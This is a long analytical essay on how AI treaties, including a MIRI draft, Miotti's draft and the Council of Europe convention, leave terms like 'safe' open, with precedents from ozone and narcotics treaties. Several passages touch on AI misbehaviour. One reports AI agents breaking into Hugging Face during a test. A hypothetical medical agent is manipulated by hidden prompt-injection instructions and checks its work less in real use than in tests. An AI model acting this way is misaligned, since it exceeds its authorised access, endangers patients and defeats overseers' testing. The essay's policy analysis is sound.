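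The Director-General then has to decide what the model must be safe from. The agreement's purpose is to prevent ASI, and a model trained only on protein data is probably a very small step toward ASI. But the model might design a toxin as readily as a medicine, like the drug-discovery system that proposed known chemical weapons. Scher and colleagues expect the technical body to check that models are not becoming dangerous in particular fields, which suggests that the Director-General could reject the model on this ground. Article IV gives no test, so two Directors-General could reach opposite decisions about the same model, depending on whether they considered only the risk of a takeover or also the risk of poisoning.

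### When does medical research become AI research?

Even if the company gets approval to train the model, its scientists might still be barred from doing the research behind it. Article VIII restricts research that would "materially advance toward ASI" or make violations harder to detect. It permits and encourages research on specific applications, including drug discovery, if this does not advance "general cognitive capabilities", but it does not define that phrase.

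If the Swiss scientists use well-known methods, their research is unrestricted at both sizes, but the company still could not legally carry out the larger training run without an exemption.

Suppose the scientists invent a training method that needs only a tenth as many operations, and it turns out to work on text too. Article VIII restricts methods that "dramatically reduce" the computing needed for general-purpose AI, so it could cover the invention even if they had tested it only on proteins, using a laptop.

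Research on a specific application has led to general advances in AI before. Google researchers introduced the transformer, the design behind today's large language models, in a 2017 paper that tested it mostly on translation. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer reduced the computing needed for a given level of ability by a factor of 7.2. An official reading the research plan in early 2017 could reasonably have classed it as work on a specific application and approved it.

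In a third case, biologists might want to give the model instructions in plain English, so the company might add millions of scientific papers to the training data. The model would then learn to read, summarise and perhaps reason about subjects other than proteins. At some point as these abilities broadened, the company would be developing a general-purpose system, but the draft does not define that point.

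The technical body's Research Controls division, to which every member sends a representative, would decide such questions. It classes restricted research as either controlled, which scientists may do under monitoring, or prohibited. It can also change the boundary between these categories and the definition of restricted research, so it could remove the protection that Article VIII's current wording gives the Swiss scientists.

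The list of approved techniques creates a further obstacle, because developers may use only the methods on it for models above 10^22 FLOP. Protein models often contain specialised components, such as ones that treat a molecule the same way regardless of its orientation. If the technical body had not listed such a component, the scientists could use it in a small model but not in either version of theirs. Scher and colleagues would also treat novel methods in a monitored run as evidence of restricted research, so an original but harmless idea could look suspicious.

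A mistake could have serious consequences, since Article IX requires every member to punish restricted research severely enough to deter it. In a footnote, Scher and colleagues suggest that states might consider treating the deliberate pursuit of ASI as a crime against humanity. If they did, lawyers would need to keep the presumption in Article II out of criminal trials. Otherwise, a scientist who exceeded a limit might have to prove that she had not been deliberately pursuing ASI.

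They cite the American Atomic Energy Act of 1946 as the precedent for controlling information in this way. It made all information about building nuclear weapons secret by default, including anything private citizens discovered for themselves, unless a commission released it. In 1979 the government sued to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from publishing an article on how the hydrogen bomb works, but dropped the case, so the courts never settled whether the rule was constitutional. The Swiss scientists would be better off than American physicists were, because Article VIII permits research by default. But if they accidentally found a general shortcut, they would have to recognise it and report it through a secure government channel.

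### Miotti's simpler draft

The 2023 Miotti draft has no exceptions. It requires states to regulate systems above 10^21 FLOP and prohibit those above 10^24. Between these thresholds, a developer must show that it is following "appropriate regulations and safeguards", which each state chooses for itself. A Swiss model in this range would therefore need approval only from Switzerland. A Swiss model above 10^24 FLOP would be illegal however harmless it was, and could be allowed only by raising the threshold for everyone.

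Miotti's ban also covers possession and use, so it would apply to the dozens of existing models that exceed 10^24 FLOP. A hospital using one of them to summarise patients' notes would have to stop. Scher and colleagues would let it continue, because they restrict the training of new systems but allow existing ones to run under monitoring.

A serious argument against any exceptions is that if training runs above the limit are safe, the limit is too low and should rise for everyone, and if they are dangerous, they are dangerous whoever conducts them. This is persuasive against exempting a trusted company or an international laboratory, because a good reputation doesn't make a system easier to control. It is weaker against exempting protein models, because the amount of computing is only a proxy for danger, and a model's data and design also affect what it can do.

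Miotti's draft sets numerical thresholds but also relies on terms that are open to interpretation. It bans "highly dangerous" systems of any size, and its definition of dangerous systems includes any that pose "severe global or national security risks". A government worried about toxins could use this definition to ban the smaller Swiss model. Miotti defines ASI as AI that exceeds human performance in "most or all domains". Someone would have to list the domains before anyone could tell whether a system exceeded human performance in most of them.

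Miotti defines FLOP as 32-bit operations, but developers now use 16-bit or 8-bit numbers for most training, which are faster though less precise. A company could therefore argue that most of its operations don't count. Scher and colleagues prevent this by counting either the total number of operations or the 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher.

The most damaging gap is that Miotti's draft requires states to report "large concentrations of advanced hardware" to international authorities without defining "large". It defines advanced hardware as chips that can be used to build systems above 10^21 FLOP. A single H100 could do that in about 12 days, so the definition excludes very little, and whether a cluster must be reported depends on how many chips count as a large concentration. If a government decided that this meant more than 10,000 H100s, it could keep a cluster of exactly 10,000 secret,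 even though that cluster could reach the treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP in little more than a day.

Filling such a gap takes a lot of judgement, as the MIRI draft's limit of 16 H100s shows. Scher and colleagues wanted a cluster size that few hobbyists own and that would need about two years to complete an illegal training run. They also had to consider what inspectors can find, since 100,000 chips are easy to locate but fewer than 100 may be difficult. They concede that the limit might have to fall to 8. Because the limit is a number, a government that disputed it could not claim to have misunderstood it.

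### Official language in autumn 2026

American and Chinese officials have so far discussed warnings and testing, not limits on training. When Trump and Xi Jinping met in September 2026, they agreed to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits by November (Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). They also agreed to create a channel for reporting incidents.

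On 10 November the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the next round to cover exchanging best practices for testing advanced models before release and "keeping human judgment firmly in command" (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). That phrase would need as much interpretation as "safe". If an officer has ten seconds to approve each target a computer selects, and approves them all, the two governments might disagree about whether human judgement is in command.

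The incident channel already has this problem. The Tribune's *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* (2026) points out that there is no shared definition of an AI incident, whereas both sides in the Cold War knew what a nuclear incident was. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test. It is unclear whether Washington would have to report a similar attack to Beijing, or only one that reached a Chinese network. According to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026), the channel was still not working shortly before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November.

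Other governments have used language closer to that of the draft treaties. In September, 22 political leaders called on the United Nations to consider a body that could set standards, verify compliance and convene states when AI systems cross capability thresholds. They did not specify the thresholds. The United States and China did not sign. *AI global governance needs China to sign on*, in The Indian Express, reports that at the UN Security Council, Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, rejected any centralised international control of AI.

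### Civilian research in the hands of two governments

The Tribune objects to Washington and Beijing settling these matters without other countries. A hotline doesn't restrict laboratories elsewhere, but the MIRI draft would let either government stop a Swiss company from training a model that designs medicines. China might block the training because the model could also design toxins, or because a Chinese company was working on a rival. The inspectors don't have to give reasons, so the Swiss company might never learn why it was stopped.

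A company that is refused permission would also have nowhere to appeal. Under Article XI, only a state can raise a dispute. If the states can't resolve it themselves, it goes to the Executive Council, where the government that refused has a seat and a veto. The technical body has access to the company's code and data, and must pass everything it receives to the United States and China. Article X requires the body to protect commercial secrets, but this would do little to reassure a company whose competitors are American and Chinese.

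Switzerland could stay out of the agreement, but members would normally refuse to sell it AI chips. If it joined and later withdrew, it would have to give a year's notice and remove or disable every cluster above the limit.

Scher and colleagues reply that AI changes quickly, so an agreement that needed dozens of governments to approve each revision would fall behind. They also think that the United States and China would dominate any workable agreement because both lead in AI, and that neither would join without a large say in it. The council can admit other countries later.

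The need to act quickly is a good reason to let the Director-General tighten a limit overnight, but a weaker one for giving her and two governments unlimited discretion over exceptions, because a company planning a large protein model can usually wait a few weeks for a decision.

They also rely on the vetoes to stop officials from imposing needless restrictions. A veto protects researchers when the technical body wants to tighten the rules, but it works against them when the body wants to grant an exception, because one government can block the exception and nobody can overrule that government.

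Their best reply is that the restrictions are narrow. Anyone could train small models freely, existing systems would keep running, and research on medicine, materials or the climate would be legal as long as it didn't make AI more capable in general. Scher and colleagues hope for "negligible collateral damage" outside AI but accept that the restrictions may have to be fairly broad within it. Most biologists would probably never meet an inspector, but those who needed very large models would, and they might have the most to offer patients.

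Scher and colleagues respond to the charge that the agreement would encourage authoritarian government by arguing that the alternative is worse. Without an agreement, they expect between one and ten people to control the first superintelligence, if anyone can control it. Someone who shares that expectation may consider a few unjustified refusals a small harm by comparison. But the draft could reduce that harm while keeping its limits and emergency powers. It could require inspectors to decide on a medical model within 60 days, give written reasons for any refusal, and let scientists from a third country review those reasons.

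## Who interprets an open term, and which experts gain by it

When a treaty leaves "safe" undefined, as the MIRI draft does, governments must still interpret the word by the rules in Articles 31 to 33 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969). Courts regard these rules as customary law, so they apply them even to countries that never joined the convention, such as France and the United States. The legal commentary *Article 31* points out that nobody can apply a rule without first forming some view of what it means. An inspector who refuses to approve a training run has therefore interpreted the treaty, even if she doesn't know the Vienna rules.

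### Reading "safe AI system" by the Vienna rules

Suppose a treaty lets its members export "a safe AI system" without a licence but doesn't define the phrase. Country A exports a model that rarely makes mistakes. Country B complains that criminals can easily get the model to write malicious software. Country A replies that the model works properly and is therefore safe, and the two countries take the dispute to a tribunal.

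Under Article 31 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, interpreters must read a treaty in good faith and give its terms their "ordinary meaning" in context and in the light of the treaty's object and purpose (Villiger, 2009, *Commentary on the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*). Judges consider all of these together.

The ordinary meaning slightly favours A. People call a toy safe if it is unlikely to hurt the child playing with it, even though an older brother could throw it at someone. But they call a gun cabinet without a lock unsafe because of what someone else might do with the guns. The judges can't use a dictionary to determine which of the two an AI model resembles.

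The context includes the rest of the treaty, its preamble and its annexes. If another article requires government systems to be "safe and secure", A can argue that the drafters used "secure" to mean protected against criminals and deliberately left it out of the export rule. If the preamble lists cyberattacks as a reason for the treaty, B can argue that the drafters couldn't have meant "safe" to cover a model that helps attackers. The treaty's purpose might not settle the dispute either, because many treaties are meant both to promote a technology and to prevent its misuse.

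The judges must also look at what happened after the treaty was made. Article 31, as quoted by the law firm Aceris Law, covers later agreements about interpretation, later practice that "establishes the agreement of the parties", and other relevant rules of international law. For example, one trade agreement requires governments to leave a "reasonable interval" between publishing a technical regulation and enforcing it, and in 2001 trade ministers agreed that this normally meant at least six months. An American ban on clove cigarettes took effect after three months, and Indonesia challenged it. The WTO's Appellate Body treated the ministers' decision as a later agreement on what the phrase meant and ruled against the United States on that point.

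The members of the AI treaty could settle the dispute in the same way, by agreeing that "safe" includes resistance to criminal misuse. Their practice could also settle it. If every member had exported models for ten years without testing them for misuse, and nobody had objected, A would have a strong case. But the practice has to show that the members in general agree. In the whaling case, the judges declined to treat resolutions as an agreement on interpretation because Japan had not supported them.

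A term can also have a special meaning if the parties intended one. The treatise chapter *Interpretation Applying the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* explains that a treaty's own definitions give terms special meanings in this way. Without a definition, whoever claims a special meaning has to prove it. In 1933 Norway argued that "Greenland" in certain documents meant only the colonised part of the island, and lost because it couldn't show that the word had been used so narrowly. If Country A claimed that "safe" has its engineering meaning, freedom from intolerable risk, it would need evidence that the governments intended this, such as a reference to engineering standards in an annex.

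Article 32 lets the judges consult the records of the negotiations, either to confirm their reading or to resolve a meaning that is still ambiguous, obscure or absurd. Suppose the records show that delegates deleted "and secure" from the export rule. A will say that the delegates rejected B's interpretation, and B will say that they thought the words unnecessary. At the Vienna conference, the American delegate Myres McDougal objected to separating these records from the general rule because he thought interpreters would then have to find the meaning in the text alone, which he considered impossible. His delegation tried to merge the two articles but failed.

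Article 33 covers treaties with authentic versions in more than one language. Interpreters presume that the treaty's terms mean the same in each version. If a difference remains after they have applied the other rules, they adopt the meaning that best reconciles the versions, given the treaty's purpose. This could decide the case if the treaty were in English and Chinese, because the Chinese word *anquan* means both "safe" and "secure". B could argue that a model must be both to satisfy the two versions.

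The meaning of an open term may also change over time. An 1858 treaty gave Costa Rica the right to navigate the San Juan river for "commerce". In 2009 the International Court of Justice held that this now included carrying tourists, because the parties had used a general term in a treaty of unlimited duration and must have expected its meaning to change. "Safe" is at least as general, so a court might interpret it by the testing methods in use when it hears the case.

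A competent tribunal could decide for either country. The Vienna rules determine which arguments the judges must consider, but they don't establish how easily a criminal can misuse the model or how much misuse is normal for such systems. The judges would have to ask experts, and the answers could depend on which experts they asked.

### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence (2024), opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024, is the only binding treaty devoted to AI, and it has no tribunal. It defines only one term, "artificial intelligence system", as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions or decisions. According to the explanatory report published with the treaty (Council of Europe, 2024), this definition comes from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries,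 and is meant to exclude simpler software that only follows rules written by people. The convention therefore covers a program that learned from past cases which benefit claims look fraudulent, but not one that calculates housing benefit from a formula in the regulations.

The word "safe" appears once in the convention, in the heading "Safe innovation" above Article 13. The article encourages governments to let developers test AI in supervised environments, while avoiding "adverse impacts on human rights, democracy and the rule of law". A lawyer could infer that innovation is safe if it has no such impacts. The explanatory report suggests a narrower meaning, because it lists safety beside robustness, security and accuracy as an aspect of how well a system functions. A reliable system that helps police track peaceful protesters is unsafe on the first reading but may be safe on the second,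 though the convention's other articles would still apply to it. The report can't settle the question because it says it is not an authoritative interpretation.

The drafters deliberately left other terms for governments to define. People must receive enough information to contest decisions "substantially informed" by an AI system, and the explanatory report lets each state define that phrase. Suppose a welfare officer sees a fraud score of 80 out of 100 and then refuses a claim. One government could give the claimant a right to the information because the officer saw the score. Another could require evidence that the score changed the officer's mind, which the claimant would rarely have.

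A Conference of the Parties, with a representative of each member, can make "specific recommendations" on how to interpret the convention. It can also discuss amendments and help members settle disputes. It can't impose an interpretation, and an amendment takes effect only after every member has accepted it. Members who disagree about a term must negotiate or choose another peaceful method. If every member supported a recommendation, however, judges could treat it as a later agreement on the convention's meaning under Article 31 of the Vienna Convention. The UN's International Law Commission accepted in 2018 that decisions of such conferences can have this effect.

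The Conference has not yet met, because the convention is not in force. The convention needs five ratifications, including three from Council of Europe member states. According to Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), only the European Union had ratified it by September 2026, although the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Japan had signed. The European Parliament had supported ratification by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions (SUD.UA, *Європа вводить обов’язкові правила для державних органів щодо штучного інтелекту*). Portfolio suggests that some governments are hesitating because the Conference would interpret the convention and gradually develop common expectations. If so, those governments think that even a body that can only make recommendations would have some power over what the convention's terms mean.

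Until then, each government interprets the convention for itself. The newsletter article *Western Powers Sign AI Treaty* criticizes the convention for leaving terms such as "oversight" and "transparency" open in this way. It also says that the European Court of Human Rights can enforce the convention, but the convention gives that court no role. The court could at most consider it when hearing a complaint that an AI system had violated the older European Convention on Human Rights.

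Where governments negotiate a treaty can also affect which experts later gain influence. Stoyanova's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* emphasises that the treaty has to be understood as a product of the Council of Europe, which works mainly on human rights. Each country that joins the treaty must set up or name an independent body to oversee compliance. The explanatory report's examples include data protection authorities, equality bodies and national human rights institutions, which employ many lawyers. But for reliability, the report recommends technical standards to "fill gaps", and engineers write most of those in committees such as the EU's JTC 21.

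### How experts acquire a term

A group of experts usually gains control of an open term in four steps. A case arises that the text doesn't settle. Officials ask the group for advice. Its members answer using the methods of their own discipline. Other officials then follow that answer in similar cases, because following it is easier than starting again and treats people equally.

Suppose the members of the export treaty ask a panel of machine-learning evaluators whether A's model is safe. The evaluators give the model 2,000 test questions and approve it because fewer than 20 of its answers are harmful. The next exporter tests its own model on the same questions before applying. After 30 such approvals, a lawyer who thinks that a safe system must also protect privacy has to explain why nobody raised privacy in the earlier cases. Under the Vienna rules, approvals that all the members accept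 may even count as practice that shows what "safe" means.

In 1992, the political scientist Peter Haas called groups that gain this kind of influence "epistemic communities". These are networks of professionals with recognised expertise in a field and an authoritative claim to knowledge that policymakers need. Their members share beliefs about what causes a problem, standards for judging evidence, values, and a policy they want to promote. The shared values and policy make the concept narrower than a profession. A school of economists who want governments to follow a particular policy may qualify, although economists as a whole do not.

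Haas thought that expert communities gain influence mainly when politicians are uncertain, because politicians then need someone to tell them what is happening and what their own interests are. An undefined term adds legal uncertainty to the scientific uncertainty. The term "medical" suggests that doctors should interpret it, but several professions can claim "safe", so whoever picks the advisory body largely decides which discipline interprets the word.

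The wording of the question can also give one group an advantage. Fry (2025), in *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance*, argues that some AI technologies involve uncertainties to which nobody can assign a probability, and that regulation by "risk" reproduces dominant views about whose interests matter most. If officials must ask how large a risk is, an expert with a doubtful number may well have more influence than a community that can describe a harm but not quantify it. The remedy isn't obvious, because officials who ignored numbers could easily be swayed by whoever told the most frightening story.

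AI agents, rather than experts, may interpret the treaty in each case. *Treaty-Following AI* proposes that states build agents to refuse instructions that would breach a chosen treaty. The agents could apply the Vienna rules, or the treaty could give them special rules of interpretation and a tribunal to settle disputes. If a treaty allowed "safe" cyber operations, an agent would have to decide which operations were safe, perhaps thousands of times a day. The people who trained and tested it would then have more influence over what "safe" means than most judges, unless the tribunal regularly reviewed the agent's decisions.

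### Essential uses of ozone-depleting chemicals

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, is a favourable test of this account, because Haas credited an epistemic community of atmospheric scientists and sympathetic officials with much of the progress towards it. The protocol allows exemptions for "essential" uses, but its members did not agree on what counted as essential until 1992, when they adopted criteria in Decision IV/25. A use is essential only if it is necessary for health or safety, or critical for the functioning of society, and no technically and economically feasible alternative is acceptable for health and the environment. Even then, members may allow new production only if users have taken all economically feasible steps to reduce their use and emissions, and existing or recycled stocks are not enough.

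A government that wants an exemption nominates the use and explains how much of the chemical it needs and why alternatives won't do. A committee of specialists under the protocol's Technology and Economic Assessment Panel reviews the request. The panel makes a recommendation, a working group of all the members discusses it, and the members decide at their annual meeting. In 1993 they refused to allow any new production of halons, which are firefighting chemicals, in 1994. They concluded that alternatives existed for most purposes and that recycled halon could supply the rest.

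Asthma inhalers were a harder case. They used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) to propel the drug into the lungs, and rich countries had to stop producing CFCs for ordinary uses by 1996. Nobody doubted that treating asthma was necessary for health, so the argument was about alternatives. The specialist committee included lung doctors and people from the pharmaceutical industry, who could judge whether a new propellant delivered the same dose and whether patients would tolerate it. In the late 1990s manufacturers used roughly 10,000 tonnes of CFCs a year to make some 500 million inhalers. As companies introduced replacements, the members reduced the exemptions. The last exemption for inhalers allowed China about 183 tonnes in 2015.

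The experts' answers also became rules for later cases. In 2000 the members decided that CFC inhalers approved after that year would count as essential only if they met the 1992 criteria themselves, so a company could no longer rely on earlier inhalers having qualified. The criteria gave less guidance on who should pay. In the United States, the end of CFC inhalers removed cheap generic products from the market, and many patients had to buy more expensive patented ones.

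The members chose a different word, "critical", for exemptions covering methyl bromide, a gas that farmers used to kill pests in soil. Rich countries had to stop ordinary use by 2005. Under criteria from 1997, the government requesting an exemption has to determine that going without the gas would cause "significant market disruption", and there must be no feasible alternative. A strawberry farm would probably not qualify as necessary for health, but losing its crop could disrupt a market. The main experts were therefore specialists in soil, pests and farming, who had to compare the costs of different ways to grow strawberries and tomatoes.

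The United States asked to use 39 per cent of its 1991 level of methyl bromide in 2005, more than the 30 per cent that the Montreal Protocol had allowed for ordinary use just before the ban. The members could not agree at their annual meeting, so they held a special one in March 2004. They allowed 35 per cent, with new production limited to 30 per cent of the 1991 level. A later addition brought the American exemption for 2005 to about 9,500 tonnes. The exemption then fell almost every year, to 235 tonnes in 2016, its last year, when nearly all of it was for strawberries.

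The looser criterion let in uses that would have failed the stricter one, and American pressure determined the size of the first exemption. But American officials still had to justify each year's request to specialists who knew what farmers elsewhere were using instead, which probably helps explain why the exemption shrank.

### Medical and scientific purposes

The Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs (1961) requires states to limit the use of drugs such as morphine and cannabis to "medical and scientific purposes", but does not define the phrase. According to the official UN commentary on the convention, the meaning of "medical" depends on the state of medicine at the time and may include legitimate traditional medicine.

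Three bodies share most of the work. An expert committee of the World Health Organization (WHO) reviews the evidence on a drug's dangers and medical value, and WHO then recommends how strictly to control it. The International Narcotics Control Board, whose 13 members serve as individuals, examines each country's estimate of the drugs it needs for medicine and research, and monitors whether governments follow the convention. The UN Commission on Narcotic Drugs, made up of 53 governments, votes on WHO's recommendations. Under this convention, it can accept or reject a recommendation but can't replace it with its own.

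The open wording has allowed medicine to change. Swiss doctors began to prescribe heroin to long-term addicts in 1994, and the Swiss government considered this medical treatment. The control board had doubts and wanted WHO to arrange an independent evaluation. Doctors asked whether the patients were healthier and committed fewer crimes, while a police officer might have asked whether they were still taking heroin, which they were. Once the dispute was about evidence from patients, doctors had the stronger claim to judge it.

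The phrase also has limits. When Canada legalised recreational cannabis in 2018, its government admitted that the law would contravene some of its obligations under the drug treaties, rather than claim that recreational use was a medical purpose. The control board protested but had no practical way to make Canada reverse the law.

The vote on cannabis in December 2020 showed how the bodies can disagree. Cannabis was in Schedule I of the convention, which imposes the standard controls, and also in Schedule IV, for especially dangerous drugs with little medical value. WHO's experts had found in 2018 that cannabis-based medicines could help with some conditions, and WHO recommended removing cannabis from Schedule IV. The Commission postponed its decision twice, then accepted the recommendation by 27 votes to 25, with one abstention. If one government had switched from yes to no, the recommendation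 would have failed on a tie. Cannabis stayed in Schedule I, so states still had to limit it to medical and scientific purposes.

On the same day, the Commission rejected WHO's other recommendations on cannabis. One, which lost heavily, would have exempted preparations consisting mainly of cannabidiol, a compound that doesn't make people high. WHO's medical experts could choose which questions came to a vote, but governments decided which recommendations to accept.

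### One medical agent, four sets of questions

Suppose a treaty or statute permits "safe" medical AI agents, and a hospital group wants to use one for 100,000 patients on blood thinners. These drugs prevent clots, but too high a dose can cause severe bleeding. The agent would read blood tests, change doses and answer patients' messages.

In a year-long trial, serious bleeds fall from 600 to 450 overall but rise from 30 to 60 among the 5,000 patients who need an interpreter. In separate tests, attackers who hide instructions in patients' messages get the agent to prescribe a dangerous dose in 3 of 200 attempts. The agent checks its calculations in 99 per cent of test cases but only 90 per cent of real ones.

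| Expert community | First question | Evidence it would ask for | Likely answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety engineers | What happens when the agent gets a dose wrong? | Failure rates and hazards in these hospitals | Permit it with a separate device that blocks extreme doses |
| Machine-learning evaluators | Will it behave in use as it did in tests? | Results on new cases, and signs that it recognises tests | Wait until someone explains the missing checks |
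| Security officials | Who could use it to hurt a patient? | Attack tests and a list of who has access | Refuse until the hidden instructions stop working |
| Rights lawyers | Who is worse off, and can they challenge it? | Results for each group, explanations and a complaints procedure | Refuse until patients who need interpreters are no longer at higher risk |

All four answers are reasonable. The engineers can point out that refusing the agent would mean 150 more serious bleeds a year. The lawyers can reply that the risk has doubled for patients with interpreters, from 0.6 to 1.2 per cent, and fallen to about 0.4 per cent for everyone else. They would ask why the hospital can't use the agent only for the patients it helps.

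That compromise might satisfy the engineers and the lawyers, but other remedies conflict. Security officials could stop the agent from reading patients' messages so that instructions hidden in them never reach it, but patients who find it hard to telephone in English would lose an easy way to report bleeding. Lawyers might want the hospital to keep a full record of every decision so that patients can challenge it, while a security official would see that record as a large store of medical data for someone to steal.

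An official who must apply the word "safe" could consult all four groups, but she would need a way to decide when they disagreed. Under the same wording of the rule, the agent would probably go into use within months if she asked the engineers first and treated the others' concerns as conditions to add later, but it might take years if she needed all four to approve.

More specific wording would change who has the strongest claim to be consulted. "Secure" would favour the security officials, and "consistent with human rights" would favour the lawyers. The Council of Europe's convention requires governments to consider how severe and how likely the effects on rights are and, where appropriate, to take account of the views of people affected and require testing before first use. A health ministry could use this to justify consulting everyone in the table, but "where appropriate" would also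 let it leave some of them out.

### What changed when the institutes changed their names

In 2025, two governments dropped the word "safety" from the names of their AI testing bodies. The United Kingdom renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February, and the United States turned its own AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June. If wording determines which experts matter, the tests these bodies run should have changed too.

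Much of the testing stayed the same. In November 2024, when both still had "safety" in their names, the two institutes published a joint evaluation of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They tested its knowledge of biology, its skill at cyberattacks and software development, and how well its safeguards resisted attempts to get round them. Most of these topics fit "security" at least as well as "safety". After the name change, the British institute kept testing for dangerous capabilities and also launched a programme to fund alignment research, which few people would call security in the ordinary sense.

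The less central topics changed more. When the British government announced the AI Safety Institute in 2023, it included bias and misinformation among the risks to study. In 2025 it renamed the institute the AI Security Institute, said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, and set up a team there with the Home Office to work on criminal misuse. This opened a possible role for experts on fraud and child abuse, while removing one for specialists in discrimination.

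The American body took on a more openly national task. In September 2025 it published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The evaluation compared them with American models on performance, cost and security, and measured how often they repeated narratives favoured by the Chinese Communist Party. This last measurement draws on expertise in Chinese propaganda, which would have been of little use in the joint evaluation of 2024.

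The new names probably didn't cause these changes. Donald Trump had returned to office in January 2025 with a different policy on AI, and British ministers had their own reasons to emphasise crime and national security. The governments used the names to announce decisions they had already made. The names are also a weak test of how governing terms work, because nobody's permission to sell or train a model depended on whether the institute's name included "safety". A name may still have some effect later, for example on who applies to work there or what a minister thinks the staff should study.

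### Whether states and budgets matter more

A sceptic would say that this argument overstates the influence of wording. States write the treaties, appoint the experts and pay for their work, and a powerful state can ignore advice it dislikes. On this view, governments decide which experts they want to hear from and then choose wording that suits those experts.

The funding of the British and American AI safety institutes supports the sceptic's view. The British one started with about £100 million and the American one with about $10 million, so although both had the same name at the time, Britain could hire more people and run more tests. Canada's cannabis law also supports this view, since neither the doctors nor the control board could stop a government that was willing to break its promise.

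The two older treaties support a more limited version of the claim. Governments had final authority under both, and they used it. But a government that wanted cannabis out of Schedule IV first needed a WHO recommendation, which it could not have got just by lobbying for votes in the Commission. A government that wanted an exemption for inhalers had to convince specialists that no alternative would work. Governments could still pursue their interests, but these procedures made some interests much easier to defend than others.

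The methyl bromide exemption is the best evidence that the wording itself matters, because the same governments used "essential" for one group of chemicals and a looser criterion, "critical", for another. Agricultural interests helped to get the looser criterion adopted, and they had a reason to care about it only because the wording would affect later decisions, when specialists and foreign governments examined each request.

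Budgets still affect who takes part. The experts on the ozone panels are mostly unpaid, and many depend on an employer or a government to support their work. This favours large companies, as it does on JTC 21. A treaty can reduce their advantage by paying for travel and staff time, and the ozone treaty pays for some experts from developing countries to attend.

The sceptic's case is strongest where a text leaves a term open and names no body to interpret it. The Council of Europe's convention comes close, because its Conference can only make recommendations and members apply most of the terms domestically. A government with 200 specialists could, within a year, publish detailed guidance on what "substantially informed" means, while a government with three might copy that guidance.

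## Whether key terms should be left undefined

The argument for defining a term such as "safe" in a treaty is that people can obey a rule only if they can identify what it forbids, and that whoever is strongest or nearest will decide whatever the text leaves open. The argument for leaving the term undefined is that definitions go out of date, precise ones encourage evasion, and arguing over them can prevent an agreement.

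People can obey a rule whose key term is undefined. Drivers obey the law against careless driving, mostly by staying well clear of anything a court might call careless. Developers can do the same, but it can be expensive. Suppose a company expects to earn €100 million from a model and sees a 30 per cent chance that a regulator will call it unsafe and impose a fine of €500 million. The expected fine is €150 million, so the company drops a model that would probably have been legal. A more reckless company, which puts the chance at 5 per cent, expects a fine of €25 million and goes ahead with a similar model. The undefined term deters the cautious company but not the reckless one, which is a better argument for a definition than the claim that people cannot obey a rule without one.

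Where nobody has authority to interpret a text, the parties applying it mostly decide what its undefined terms mean. Under the EU AI Act, for example, the provider sets its own level of acceptable risk. But Japan could not decide for itself what counted as scientific whaling once a court had jurisdiction. Powerful states also dominate the drafting of definitions, so a definition helps weaker states only if they have more influence during the negotiations than afterwards. Weaker states usually do, because they can still refuse to join.

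### Deciding in advance or afterwards

In *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), the Harvard law professor Louis Kaplow compared the costs of having lawmakers settle what a law requires before people act with the costs of leaving judges to settle it afterwards. He called the first kind of law a rule, such as a speed limit, and the second a standard, such as a ban on "excessive speed". A rule costs more to write, but a standard costs more each time someone has to advise on it or apply it. Rules are therefore cheaper when similar cases come up often, and standards are cheaper when cases are rare or differ greatly.

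Suppose a regulator would have to spend €2 million on research to define when a translation system is safe. Checking each system would then cost €10,000, instead of €110,000 for expert evidence without the definition. The definition would save €100,000 per system and pay for itself after 20 systems, so a regulator that expects 500 translation systems should write it. If it expects only two systems that can run a national power grid unaided, it should judge each one on expert evidence.

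Kaplow also compares how people behave under rules and standards. If a rule is easy to look up, more people will know what it requires, whereas people who can't afford good advice about a standard have to guess at its meaning.

The comparison is harder for rare but catastrophic risks. A judge can decide after a crash that a driver was going too fast, but a ruling that a superintelligence was unsafe might come too late to help anyone. The treaty could still leave "safe" undefined if a licensing body applied an open standard before training starts, though this would delay every applicant.

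### How fast a limit on computing ages

Scher and colleagues at MIRI report that the number of operations needed to train an AI to a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. If so, two years after signing, a training run of 10^24 FLOP, the upper limit in their draft agreement, could produce an AI as capable as one that needed 9 × 10^24 FLOP at signing.

Their figure comes from a 2024 study by Anson Ho and colleagues, *Algorithmic progress in language models*, which estimated that the computing needed halves about every eight months. The 95 per cent confidence interval was five to 14 months, or annual improvements of about 5.3-fold to 1.8-fold. The table adds a rate of 6-fold, slightly above that range.

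| Annual improvement | What a 10^24 FLOP run achieves after two years, in FLOP at signing | H100 chips that then do the work of 16 at signing | Years until a 10^22 FLOP run matches 10^24 at signing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8-fold | 3.2 × 10^24 | 4.9 | 7.8 |
| 3-fold | 9 × 10^24 | 1.8 | 4.2 |
| 5.3-fold | 2.8 × 10^25 | 0.6 | 2.8 |
| 6-fold | 3.6 × 10^25 | 0.4 | 2.6 |

The last two columns are the most troubling for the MIRI draft, which lets anyone own 16 H100s without monitoring and train models below 10^22 FLOP without approval. At a threefold improvement each year, two chips would do the work of 16 after two years, and after about four years anyone could legally and privately do what the treaty had banned at signing. Scher and colleagues warn that consumer computers would eventually become dangerous. They doubt that inspectors could monitor these computers and think it would be wrong to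 try.

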